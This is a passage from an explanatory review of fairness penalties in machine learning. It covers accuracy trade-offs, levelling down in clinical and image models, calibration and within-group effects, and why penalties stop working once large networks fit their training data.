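| Bank, job | 89.7%, 1.7 points | 89.7%, 1.4 points | 89.7%, 1.1 points |
| HHP, age | 86.0%, 39.7 points | 85.5%, 30.8 points | 86.4%, 38.9 points |

The full search always shrank the gap without lowering accuracy, but the size of the reduction varied widely. The gap shrank by more than four fifths on COMPAS, about a fifth on Adult and only 2% on HHP. A larger reduction on HHP, of nine points, lowered accuracy by half a point, which is the usual trade-off.

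A sweep over λ alone rarely found these models. On the validation data, only one model from this narrow search on COMPAS met the standard on most of the fairness measures, and none did on Adult or Bank, so Islam and colleagues had to relax the accuracy requirement to have results to report. In the narrow search on COMPAS, the ratio penalty improved fairness on the validation data but widened the gap in selection rates between men and women on the test data from 23.4 to 24.4 points.

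The gains in accuracy are small compared with the noise. The COMPAS test set has about 1,440 people, so the standard error of an accuracy figure is about 1.2 points, twice the reported gain of 0.6. The fair models also had ten times as many attempts as the ordinary ones. If many equally accurate models exist, 960 ordinary networks might also have included some fairer ones, but the experiment did not test this.

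The evidence on overfitting has a similar weakness. Islam and colleagues found that, as they added layers, the ordinary network did better than the fair ones on the COMPAS training data but worse on the test data. They had switched off the standard protections against overfitting in this experiment, so the result shows that a fairness penalty can reduce overfitting in their place, but not that it adds anything when they are in use. In the legal-document study, the classifier performed best at λ = 0.1, so a small penalty appears to have improved its predictions, but it did not improve fairness.

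In a broader comparison, mostly on image datasets, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that ordinary training with well-chosen settings was competitive with specialised methods on equalized odds, while regularisation methods showed marked trade-offs. Careful tuning can apparently produce some of the gains that papers attribute to a fairness method. Islam and colleagues measured only differences in selection rates, so their experiments don't show how much of an error-rate gap a developer can close without losing accuracy.

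## Who loses accuracy: clinical prediction and levelling down

Most of the benchmark sweeps report a single accuracy figure for all groups combined. A one-point drop in that figure could come from worse predictions for the group that had the better ones, for the group the penalty was meant to help, or for both. The difference matters in medicine, where a wrong prediction can delay treatment.

### A sweep across hospital records

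Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, measured performance within each group. They used three American databases: hospital records for 198,644 Stanford patients, insurance claims for about 8.1 million people, and records of 26,170 intensive-care patients. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days, and the groups were based on age, sex, or race and ethnicity. There were nine combinations of outcome and attribute in the Stanford data, twelve in the intensive-care data, and four in the claims data, which did not record race.

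For each of these 25 combinations, the team trained neural networks with each of six penalties. Three targeted demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds by matching whole distributions of scores with MMD. The other three targeted the same criteria by matching average scores. The team tried each penalty at ten weights, from 0.001 to 10, and kept all other settings from the best unpenalised model.

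The unpenalised models already served some groups much better than others. These are the results for readmission at Stanford:

| Group | Patients | Readmitted | AUC | Average overestimate of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7,813 | 5.8% | 0.66 | 0.7 points |
| White | 107,359 | 4.9% | 0.71 | 0.2 points |
| Hispanic | 33,742 | 5.4% | 0.77 | 0.2 points |
| Asian | 29,460 | 5.4% | 0.78 | 0.7 points |
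| Other | 20,270 | 4.4% | 0.80 | 0.6 points |

The model was much worse at predicting which Black patients would be readmitted, but its scores were nearly calibrated for every group. The largest average error for any group was under one percentage point, though that is about an eighth of the readmission rate for Black patients.

The penalties usually narrowed the gap they targeted, but those for equal opportunity and equalized odds lowered performance in every group, with few exceptions, and lowered it further as λ rose. The demographic parity penalties had more varied effects. Some hardly changed performance, and one raised the AUC for Black patients in the readmission model from 0.66 to 0.69 at λ = 3.6.

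That improvement is weak evidence. The test set held a tenth of the patients, including about 780 Black patients, of whom about 45 returned to hospital. With so few, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.045, which is larger than the gain. Comparing models on the same patients removes some of this noise, but the result stood out among 1,500 combinations of data, penalty and weight, and with that many, one could stand out by chance.

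In one case the penalty increased the difference it was meant to reduce. For readmission predictions, Pfohl and colleagues measured how far each sex's predicted risks lay from those of all readmitted patients. The total was 0.0056 without a penalty and 0.0069 with an equal-opportunity penalty at λ = 10. The difference was already very small without the penalty, at about half a percentage point of predicted risk. The penalty also compared the logarithms of the risks on training data, while the measure compared the risks themselves on test data, so the measure could easily rise even as the penalty fell.

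The study may overstate the losses. Pfohl and colleagues say a constraint might have given a better trade-off than a penalty, and new settings for each λ might have recovered some performance. Even so, the losses appeared across databases and outcomes, and affected the groups that started with the worst predictions.

### How a gap closes when nobody gains

A penalty can close a gap by making predictions worse for the better-served group. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down. The invented screening model, which misses 50 of 500 ill patients in group A and 75 of 300 in group B, can reach a false negative gap of zero in several ways:

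| What changes | Ill patients missed, A | Ill patients missed, B | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 75 | 15 points | 90.0% |
| A gets worse | 125 | 75 | 0 | 86.7% |
| Both get worse | 150 | 90 | 0 | 84.9% |
| A gets worse, B gets better | 90 | 54 | 0 | 79.8% |
| B gets better | 50 | 30 | 0 | 72.0% |

If a developer reported only the gap, the last four rows would look the same, and adding accuracy would make the option that helps nobody look best. Improving group B lowers accuracy so much because the ill patients the model misses there are scattered among low scorers, nine in ten of whom are healthy. To find 45 more of them, the hospital would have to test another 450 people. It might well accept nine unnecessary tests for each illness found, but under an objective that counts all errors equally, the change is a net loss.

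Real scores vary continuously, so a penalty usually helps one group and harms the other. In the population with normally distributed scores, closing the gap leads the hospital to miss about 13 fewer ill patients in group B and 22 more in group A for every 1,000 patients. Closing it by changing only group B's cut-off would find even more ill patients in group B, but would lower accuracy by 2.3 points instead of 1.2.

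Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why levelling down is so common. Both groups have borderline predictions, so equalising a rate with the least loss of accuracy means raising it in one group and lowering it in the other. They ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. They object to it because one group's loss does nothing for the other.

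Sometimes penalising unequal error rates reduces accuracy even for the worse-served group. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise attributes such as eyeglasses in celebrity photographs, with a penalty on the equal-opportunity gap between men and women. As they strengthened the penalty, the gap narrowed, but accuracy fell both overall and for the group that started with lower accuracy.

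Zietlow and colleagues then compared several published fairness methods, averaging over 13 attributes. Every method lowered accuracy for both men and women, and all but one lowered true positive rates. The researchers' explanation is that large networks make almost no errors on their training data, so a penalty calculated on that data has little to correct, while anything that makes the network worse can narrow the gap between the groups.

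Results on chest X-rays were similar. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, 2022) compared nine methods on two large collections of images and found that the methods that equalised performance between groups did so by making it worse for every group. Together with the results from hospital records, this suggests that levelling down is common in clinical prediction, at least with neural networks.

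### The arguments over levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer first changes the least certain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". This finds more cancers but requires extra scans, and the developer continues until the false alarms become unacceptable. The only way left to close the remaining gap is to change some white patients' predictions from "high risk" to "low risk". This would leave more white patients with undetected cancer without helping any Black patient.

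Their main objection is this avoidable harm. They also argue that taking a benefit away when one could have extended it shows a lack of concern for the people who were asking for it. In 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools after a court had ordered the city to desegregate them. Black and white residents were then equally without public pools, but this did nothing to repair the insult of segregation. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that a field meant to help disadvantaged groups wastes the opportunity if it only lowers others to their level, and that most theories of distributive justice consider how well off people are as well as how equal they are.

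Strict egalitarians reply that equality is valuable in itself, so a more equal outcome is better in at least one respect even if nobody gains from it. But few philosophers think that only equality matters, and someone who also values health would rarely accept more missed cancers for the sake of equality.

A more practical reply is that some advantages come at other people's expense. A university with a fixed number of places cannot admit more applicants from one group without admitting fewer from another. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that equality can justify a loss in such cases, but they say accurate cancer detection is different, because finding one patient's tumour does not reduce anyone else's chance of a diagnosis.

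That distinction is less clear when follow-up tests are scarce. Suppose the hospital can test only 750 patients, the number its screening model already flags. To close the gap, it would have to move about 70 tests from group A to group B, and it would find seven more ill patients in B and miss 63 more in A. Group A's loss would now be necessary for group B's gain, so it would not count as levelling down in Mittelstadt and colleagues' sense, but few people would think it a good exchange. It might be if the numbers were closer, or if illness did more harm in group B because its members got treatment later. Error rates alone can't settle this, because they count every missed illness as equally harmful.

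Levelling down can also serve as a protest. When same-sex couples challenged Oregon's marriage law, Benton County stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts settled the question. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly withhold the more accurate predictions for a majority group, to press a company to improve the model for everyone else. Such a protest depends on the loss being temporary and on people knowing about it, whereas a penalty usually causes levelling down without anyone choosing it.

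### Aiming at the worst-off group

Instead of shrinking the difference between groups, a developer can try to reduce the error of whichever group has the most. This worst-group objective, also called minimax, is

minimise the largest error rate of any group

Making a better-served group worse off does not improve this objective, so it gives no incentive to level down, but it does not protect that group's accuracy either. In the exam example from Dutta and colleagues, the lowest possible error for the unprivileged group is 6.7%, so the objective is equally satisfied whether the privileged group has 2.3% error or 6.7%. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes a stricter version, which rules out any model that could be more accurate for one group without becoming less accurate for the worst-off group.

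Zietlow and colleagues tried to raise the accuracy of the worst-performing group by generating new training images. At each step, their program checked which group had the lowest accuracy on held-out data and created more examples of that group. One experiment used two groups, men and women, and another split each of these by whether the person had the attribute, making four.

| Groups and training images | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap |
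|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 | Ordinary | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| Two groups, 10,000 | Extra images | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 points |
| Four groups, about 160,000 | Ordinary | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| Four groups, about 160,000 | Extra images | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

With two groups, accuracy rose slightly overall and for the worse-off group, but the gap widened. A developer who judged models by the gap would have rejected the more accurate model. With four groups, worst-group accuracy rose by 6.3 points, overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points, and the gap almost halved. Accuracy among men who have the attribute is the true positive rate for men, so raising the lowest of the four group accuracies also tends to narrow error-rate gaps.

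Special worst-group methods may not be necessary. On the chest X-rays, Zhang found that they did no better than simply balancing the training data.

A developer can also set a minimum rate for every group, such as finding at least 80% of the ill patients in each. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this a minimum rate constraint, and they tested it on the Adult data by shifting the cut-off for each group. As they raised the minimum selection rate, women's rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. Closing the gap this way reduced accuracy more than the standard method did, as in the screening example.

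A minimum true positive rate is not enough on its own, because a model can meet it by flagging everyone. The developer also needs a limit on false positives, and someone has to decide where to set both.

### Scores that drift from the true risk

Pfohl and colleagues found that increasing the weight on the equal-opportunity or equalized-odds penalty also generally made scores less well calibrated within groups. Demographic parity penalties often had less effect. In some cases the same score came to correspond to different risks in different groups, and when this effect was large it mostly affected a few groups.

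The screening model shows how this can happen. It gives high scorers 0.9 and low scorers 0.1, and both scores match the true risk. The average score of ill patients is 0.82 in group A and 0.70 in group B, only because more of the ill patients in A are high scorers. A penalty on average scores would penalise this difference. If the model can tell the groups apart, training could remove the difference by lowering the score of group A's high scorers from 0.9 to about 0.77. Nine in ten of these patients would still be ill, so their scores would understate their risk. At a cut-off of 0.5, no decision would change, and the gap in false negative rates would still be 15 points.

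A doctor who reads the score as a probability would be misled, even though the model's accuracy and error-rate gap are unchanged. The harm is greater when doctors use the score to choose between treatments, or when a hospital applies a different cut-off from the one the developer intended.

### Unequal treatment within a group

A group's error rate can improve while some of its members lose out to others in the group. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (Lazri, Brugere and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four loan applicants. Two women score 0.50 and 0.25, and two men score 0.75 and 0.50. If the lender cuts the stronger man's score to 0.25, the two groups have identical scores, but he now ranks below the weaker man. Lowering both men's scores by 0.25 would also match the groups, and it would keep the men in order.

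*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines within-group fairness as the absence of such reversals. Nobody who gets the positive decision may have a lower probability of being positive than someone in the same group who does not get it. Group-specific thresholds meet this requirement if the probabilities are right, because a cut-off cannot change anyone's rank. A penalty can reorder people because it changes the model's coefficients.

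*Within-group fairness* (Kim, Yu and Kim, 2023) compares a neural network's decisions on the Adult data before and after adding a penalty on the selection gap. The penalty was meant to give positive predictions to more women and fewer men. With it, 350 women gained a positive prediction and 945 men lost one, but 13 women lost one and 86 men gained one. Adding a second, separately weighted penalty for changes in the wrong direction reduced the number of such changes from 99 to 46, and accuracy rose from 83.7% to 83.9%.

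The effect was larger when the penalty was on the gap in overall error rates, which is closer to equalized odds. On Adult, in at least one group, at least 5.9% of members gained a positive prediction and at least 5.9% lost one. A second penalty lowered that figure to 2.6% and slightly raised accuracy, but widened the gap from 2.5 to 3.1 points.

Lazri and colleagues varied λ on Adult, COMPAS and the Law School data, using three types of model and two penalties that match the groups' score distributions. In every case, a larger λ brought the groups closer together and changed more of the score differences between members of the same group. The changes were largest on COMPAS, where logistic regression's AUC fell from 0.74 without a penalty to 0.59 with the better of the two penalties once the groups' scores nearly matched. The team's own method, which adjusts each group's features so that its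 members keep roughly the same order, reached a similar match with an AUC of 0.72. Much of the loss therefore came from changing people's order within their groups, though the comparison favours the team's method because it uses group membership to make predictions and the penalised models do not.

These measures all treat the unpenalised model's ranking as correct. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no historical bias among people in the same group, which may be false. If the original model ranked women with career breaks too low, for instance, some reversals would be improvements. Counting reversals shows how much a penalty has rearranged people, but judging whether the new order is worse requires reliable labels.

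### Several groups at once: kidney disease

The 2020 hospital study used a single weight for all groups. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, first posted in December 2025, gives each group its own. It uses primary-care records of 67,901 high-risk patients with kidney disease to predict who would develop end-stage disease in 2019, and 2,817 did. End-stage disease requires dialysis or a transplant. The model was a logistic regression that flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, a low cut-off because missing a case does more harm than treating someone unnecessarily.

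Among patients who developed end-stage disease, the penalty compared the average scores of Black, Hispanic non-white and Asian patients, each taken separately, with the average for white patients. The data covered 8,178 Black, 2,695 Hispanic non-white, 1,434 Asian and 53,793 white patients. The model did not use race or ethnicity to make predictions. The researchers chose the weights by a random search with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, and tried 30 ways of scoring the balance between accuracy and fairness.

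The penalty changes how much each training example counts. With a weight of 0.05 for Black patients alone, for example, each Black patient who developed end-stage disease would count about 1.7 times as much as in ordinary training, and each white patient who did, about 0.8 times as much. The method thus raises one group's true positive rate and lowers the other's, as Mittelstadt and colleagues would expect.

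The table shows some of the results. Gaps are in percentage points, and a gap is counted only where the group's true positive rate is below that of white patients.

| Model | Accuracy | True positive rate | Black gap | Hispanic non-white gap | Asian gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 95% | 38% | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Penalised, best average gap | 95% | 39% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Penalised, alternative 1 | 95% | 32% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
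| Penalised, alternative 2 | 95% | 27% | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Penalised, alternative 3 | 90% | 31% | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Existing constraint method | 96% | 14% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 4% of the patients developed end-stage disease, so a model that flagged nobody would be right 96% of the time. The existing constraint method had the highest accuracy in the table and no gaps between groups, but it missed 86% of the patients who needed help.

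The second row is the most encouraging. The average gap fell from 7 points to 1, and the model found slightly more cases overall. But the average weights groups by size, and two thirds of the penalised patients were Black, so it can be small despite the 10-point gap that remained for Asian patients. Reducing that gap to 4 points lowered the overall true positive rate by 6 points. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the rate rose from about 25% to 29% for Asian patients, but fell from 40% to 33% for white patients and from 34% to 29% for Black patients. Most of the narrowing came from levelling down, and the rate fell for Black patients, one of the groups the penalty was meant to help.

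Small groups are harder to help partly because they contain so few cases. About 100 Asian patients in the data developed end-stage disease, so a few patients can move the group's true positive rate by several points. In the study's simulations with three moderately large groups, a balanced setting narrowed the average gap by 8 points and lowered accuracy by 3. With three small groups, it narrowed the gap by 7 points and lowered accuracy by 7.

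The study gives inconsistent figures for the gaps before the penalty was applied. A separate table for the unpenalised model puts the true positive rate at 38% for both Black and white patients and at 40% for Hispanic non-white patients, which would leave no gap to close for Black or Hispanic non-white patients. Only the gap for Asian patients is large in both tables.

If the gaps in the results table are right, the study's results for larger groups are less negative than those from 2020, because a penalty with separately tuned weights narrowed those groups' gaps and the model found no fewer cases overall. For the smallest group, the results are in the same direction as in the earlier work. The main results do not include AUC or calibration within each group after the penalty, so they cannot show whether the other losses that Pfohl and colleagues found also occurred in this study.

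## Large neural networks: when raising the weight does little

Zietlow and colleagues attributed levelling down in image recognition to large networks making almost no errors on their training data. For the same reason, a developer can raise λ, the weight on an error-rate penalty, several times over and find that the gap between groups on new data hardly changes.

### How the training gap disappears

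Suppose the hospital trains a neural network with enough parameters to classify every patient in the training data correctly. The invented figures below show its false negative rates.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, training patients | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Midway, training patients | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| End of training, training patients | 0% | 0% | 0 |
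| End of training, new patients | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

At first the network's predictions are random, so it misses about half the ill patients in each group. It then learns the main pattern in the data, which works better for group A, and a gap opens between the groups' miss rates. The penalty affects training while this gap exists. But the network goes on to fit the remaining patients, including those the main pattern gets wrong, until it misses no ill patient in either group.

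The penalty is now zero, so changing its weight λ does not change the objective. Smooth surrogates for the penalty also fall almost to zero. A network that fits its data closely gives nearly every ill patient a score close to 1, so the average and distribution of these scores are almost identical in the two groups. The slope of the penalty shrinks too, because each patient's contribution contains the factor score × (1 − score), which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99.

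The gap remains for new patients because the network fitted the hard training cases using details specific to those patients. New patients don't share these details, so the network's predictions for them depend on the main pattern.

A perfect fit also removes any gap in accuracy or average loss, so penalties on those quantities fail in the same way. Demographic parity is different because it ignores the labels. In the screening example, a model with no errors would still have a selection gap of 20 points, and a penalty on that gap would add 0.2λ to the objective. Training can reduce that term only by misclassifying someone, so λ still matters. If both groups have the same base rate in the training data, however, a perfect fit also satisfies demographic parity, and the penalty fails like the others.

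### Varying the size of the network

Veldanda and colleagues tested the effect of the weight, λ, by training networks of many sizes with MinDiff, which penalises differences between groups' score distributions. They applied the penalty to people whose true label is positive, set λ to 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and averaged ten runs at each setting.

One of their two datasets was CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of celebrities. The networks had to recognise blond hair, and the groups were men and women. Only 15% of the people are blond and 6% of those are men, so the training set has roughly 1,500 blond men and 23,000 blond women. Unpenalised networks missed blond men far more often than blond women. The team varied the network's width, the number of channels in its first block, from 1 to 64. Networks with a width of 11 or more could fit all the training data.

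The table gives error on test photographs, followed by the false negative gap in points.

| Width | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7%, 48.8 | 5.6%, 39.9 | 5.5%, 40.5 | 5.5%, 37.1 |
| 9 | 5.3%, 44.8 | 5.7%, 42.4 | 5.8%, 40.9 | 5.5%, 42.4 |
| 19 | 5.4%, 44.0 | 5.3%, 42.5 | 5.4%, 42.6 | 5.5%, 41.3 |
| 64 | 5.0%, 42.5 | 5.1%, 43.1 | 5.3%, 41.8 | 5.4%, 41.6 |

At width 5, the penalty cut the gap by about 12 points and raised error by 0.7 points. Most of that reduction came from the first step, to λ = 0.5. At width 64, the gap fell by one point, which is less than the uncertainty of about two points in each figure. Error rose by 0.4 points, well outside its uncertainty, so the penalty made the larger network less accurate without measurably reducing the gap.

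That loss of accuracy also suggests that the penalty was active for part of training. In the training records, a large network with λ = 1.5 reached zero prediction loss and zero training gap at the same point, after about 20,000 of 48,000 steps. Before then, the penalty could still influence which of the many perfect fits the network ended up with, and it apparently led to a slightly worse one. In a small network, the training gap stayed above zero until the end of training.

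Even the successful case left a gap of 37 points. The sweep stopped at a weight of 1.5, so it doesn't show how much further a higher one would have narrowed the gap in the small networks.

The other dataset, Waterbirds, contains pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The groups are the backgrounds, and most water birds appear over water. The team took features from a fixed image network, made between 10 and 10,000 random combinations of them, and trained a logistic regression on these. The model could fit all 4,795 training images once it had about 400 combinations. With fewer, raising λ cut the gap substantially and lowered accuracy only slightly, but with more, it had no effect on either.

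### Stopping the network from fitting everything

If the penalty fails because no training errors remain, one remedy is to leave some. Veldanda and colleagues combined MinDiff with several standard guards against overfitting:

- Early stopping ends training once the loss on separate validation data stops improving, which usually happens before the network has fitted every example.
- Weight decay penalises large coefficients, which makes an exact fit harder.
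- Flooding replaces the prediction loss L with |L − b| + b, where b is a small positive number. With b = 0.1, a loss of 0.06 counts as 0.14, so training pushes it back up. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 90%, so the penalty always has something to act on.

To compare the results, they set separate cut-offs for men and women on validation data so that the false negative gap was at most ten points, then measured the remaining error. Lower figures mean a better trade-off. These are the results for CelebA, with λ = 1.5 in every row but the first.

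| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.9% | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Penalty alone | 6.4% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Penalty, weight decay of 0.001 | 5.8% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Penalty, weight decay of 0.1 | 6.2% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Penalty, early stopping | 6.4% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Penalty, flooding at 0.1 | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

For the largest network, early stopping and flooding lowered error from 6.1% to 4.7%. Neither helped at width 5, where the network could not fit all its data. The right amount of weight decay depended on the size of the network, and the value that helped at width 64 did nothing at width 19. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay worked well and flooding made little difference, so a developer would have to try several methods. Smaller batches helped only near the width at which networks begin to fit all their data.

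It is less clear how much of the gain came from the penalty. The 4.7% error is lower than the ordinary network's 5.0% before any change to its cut-offs, so early stopping and flooding probably made the network more accurate in general. The CelebA results do not include either method at λ = 0, which would have separated this effect from the penalty's.

With early stopping at width 64, error fell from 5.5% at λ = 0.5 to 4.8% at λ = 1 and 4.7% at λ = 1.5. Without early stopping, error rose slightly, from 5.9% to 6.1%. A larger weight therefore seems to have helped once training stopped early. With flooding, error was 4.8%, 4.8% and 4.7% at the three weights, so there is little sign that the weight mattered.

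### Penalties that work only on the training data

A penalty can also fail while it is still active, because the network may close the gap on its training data without closing it for new people. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found this in face recognition. They penalised the difference between men's and women's average loss while training networks on more than 185,000 photographs of 9,177 celebrities, then tested the networks on photographs of 1,000 others.

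The network names the person in each photograph during training, and matches a photograph to the most similar one in a reference set during the test. Training and test accuracy are therefore not comparable, but the gaps between groups still show whether the penalty worked.

| Penalty weight | Training accuracy, men and women | Test accuracy, men and women | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7%, 94.7% | 93.2%, 88.6% | 4.6 points |
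| 0.5 | 79.7%, 80.2% | 93.4%, 89.1% | 4.3 points |
| 1 | 32.8%, 34.1% | 90.9%, 86.9% | 4.0 points |
| 3 | 0%, 0% | 7.1%, 5.9% | 1.2 points |

The unpenalised network still had a three-point gap on its training data, so the penalty had a gap to reduce. A weight of 0.5 removed that gap but changed the test gap by only 0.3 points. At a weight of 3, the test gap was small because the network recognised very few people correctly.

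Cherepanova and colleagues also tried a method that demands a clearer separation between women's faces during training. In a larger network, it narrowed the accuracy gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people in the training set, but widened it from 4.2 to 8.1 points on people the network had never seen.

Their other experiment used CheXpert, chest X-rays labelled for five conditions. They measured the gap as the difference between men's and women's AUC, averaged over the conditions. The penalty was an average-score surrogate for equalized odds.

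| Penalty weight | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.062 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that penalties can make a network less fair on new data. The training gap was almost zero from the start, which fits the mechanism above. But the test set has only 234 images, about 105 of them from women, so an AUC for one condition in one sex can be based on very few patients. In the validation set, which has nearly 45,000 images, the gap was tiny without a penalty, and adding one did not change it. This is stronger evidence that the penalty had no effect than that it did harm.

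Cherepanova and colleagues tried calculating the penalty on held-out data, where the network still makes errors. On the X-rays, the equalized-odds penalty left a test gap of 0.091, about the same as before. For face recognition, the gap was 4.8 points without the penalty, 4.3 at a weight of 0.5 and 6.0 at a weight of 1. Images used to calculate the penalty during training are in effect training data, so the network can overfit to them too.

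One penalty, which equalised men's and women's average loss, did appear to work on the X-rays. It cut the AUC gap for consolidation, a condition in which part of the lung fills with fluid, from 0.088 to 0.016. It also widened the differences between age groups for the same condition. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute this to the flexibility of large networks, which can shift their decisions for a whole cluster of similar images at once. The same small test set limits this result, but a developer who penalises a gap between two groups should check for gaps between other groups.

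### Small models with little group data

Even a small network can overfit a penalty if it is flexible relative to the data used to compute that penalty. In *FRAPPÉ*, Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) trained a network with three layers of 128 units on the Adult census data. Every record had an income label, but only some had a group label, as often happens when people decline to state their sex or race. The prediction loss used all the records, while the MinDiff penalty could use only those with a group label.

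When all the records had group labels, the gap in false positive rates was small on both training and test data. When only 0.1% had them, the training gap soon vanished while the test gap kept growing. The Adult dataset has about 45,000 records, so the penalty depended on a few dozen people at most, and the network could satisfy it by adjusting its scores for them alone.

Early stopping reduced this overfitting, but no single stopping point worked well for the whole task, because the network needs many steps to learn to predict income from the full dataset and very few to overfit a few dozen people. Even at the best stopping point, MinDiff struggled to beat a crude baseline that randomly replaced some of an ordinary model's predictions with the favourable outcome. Ţifrea and colleagues got better results by training the predictor first and then a small fairness correction. They also cite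 earlier work in which performance did not collapse when 10% of records had group labels, so the problem may occur only when such labels are very scarce.

In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on COMPAS and Adult with several penalties and compared the gap between groups on training and test data. The gap was larger on test data for every method, including ordinary training, and the difference was greatest when there were few training examples. Some penalties reduced this difference slightly, while others doubled it.

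They also proved limits on how large the difference can be. For equalized odds, the limit depends on the size of the smallest combination of group and label, such as women who reoffended. If that combination has n people, changing one person's record can move the sum of the two error-rate gaps by at most 2/(n + 2), which is 0.2 percentage points when n is 1,000 and 20 when n is 8. A large dataset can therefore still have too few people in one combination for the penalty.

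Demographic parity penalties also overfitted in these experiments. They stay active even when a network fits its training data perfectly, but the network can still close the selection gap on that data without closing it on new data. Laakom and colleagues reduced this overfitting by drawing half of every training batch from each group. With 2,500 COMPAS records and an average-score penalty, this cut the test gap between men and women from 2.6 points to 0.3. With 250 records, the gap fell only from 5.6 to 4.2. They tested this method on demographic parity, and the equivalent for equalized odds would be to balance batches by both group and label.

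Other common models can also reach zero training error. In *OxonFair* (2024), decision trees, random forests and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many trees, fitted standard tabular datasets perfectly with default settings, and a popular constraint method then failed to enforce fairness. The fairness toolkit introduced in the paper instead adjusts cut-offs on validation data not used in training.

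### Pretrained models

Many developers now start from a model that another organisation has trained on a very large dataset. Some keep this model fixed and train only a small classifier on its output, while others adjust the whole model (fine-tuning). The experiments so far suggest that pretraining alone does not prevent the problem. The Waterbirds features came from a pretrained network, and the penalty still had no effect once the classifier on top could fit every image. The X-ray network was also pretrained on ordinary photographs. After fine-tuning, its average AUC was about 0.95 on training images and 0.75 on validation images.

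The penalty worked in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*. This 2024 study used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to detect toxic comments. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the numbers that the model's last layer produced for each comment. Without a penalty, this classifier flagged harmless comments about Muslims 2.24 times as often as those about Christians, and those about Jews 1.71 times as often.

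The researchers then added MinDiff on the false positives and varied λ. The groups' false positive rates moved closer together without a large fall in AUC, and the trade-off was generally better than with a correction after training. They also asked PaLM 2 directly whether comments were toxic and added an instruction to be fair, which, unlike MinDiff, has no weight for a developer to raise. False positive rates for comments about Muslims and Jews stayed about 40% higher than for those about Christians.

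The MinDiff experiment kept the language model fixed and trained a logistic regression on its output. A logistic regression is unlikely to fit every comment in a large collection, so training errors probably remained for the penalty to act on. The result supports the training-error explanation, but it does not show what would happen if a developer fine-tuned the whole language model, which could fit far more of its training data.

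Recent work has not settled that question. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) comes closest. It fine-tunes a model that handles both images and text, using LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. It sets λ to 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but it penalises the largest gap in accuracy between groups. Groups can have equal accuracy but widely different false negative rates, as in the screening model, so this penalty could miss the difference in false negative rates entirely.

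Other studies of image models differ in similar ways. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) re-examines a penalty used in fine-tuning on medical images. The penalty matches distributions between groups and does not target error rates. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* includes an error-rate penalty only as a comparison for its method, which changes the data. Changing the weight on Kenfack and colleagues' adversarial penalty did have an effect, but they trained on so many synthetic tables that the model was unlikely to fit them exactly.

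No one has yet published a good test of an error-rate penalty on a large pretrained model with all parameters trainable. Such a test would vary the penalty weight λ over a wide range and report the gap in error rates between groups on both training data and new data. If the gap were near zero on training data at every λ but remained on new data, the penalty would be failing in the way Veldanda and colleagues found in 2022.

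## Penalties compared with group-specific thresholds

When a penalty lowers accuracy a lot, or fails to close the gap on new data, the cause may be the penalty rather than the goal of equal error rates. Another method might close the same gap with a smaller loss of accuracy. A natural comparison is with the group-specific thresholds that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, which leave training unchanged.

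### Setting cut-offs after training

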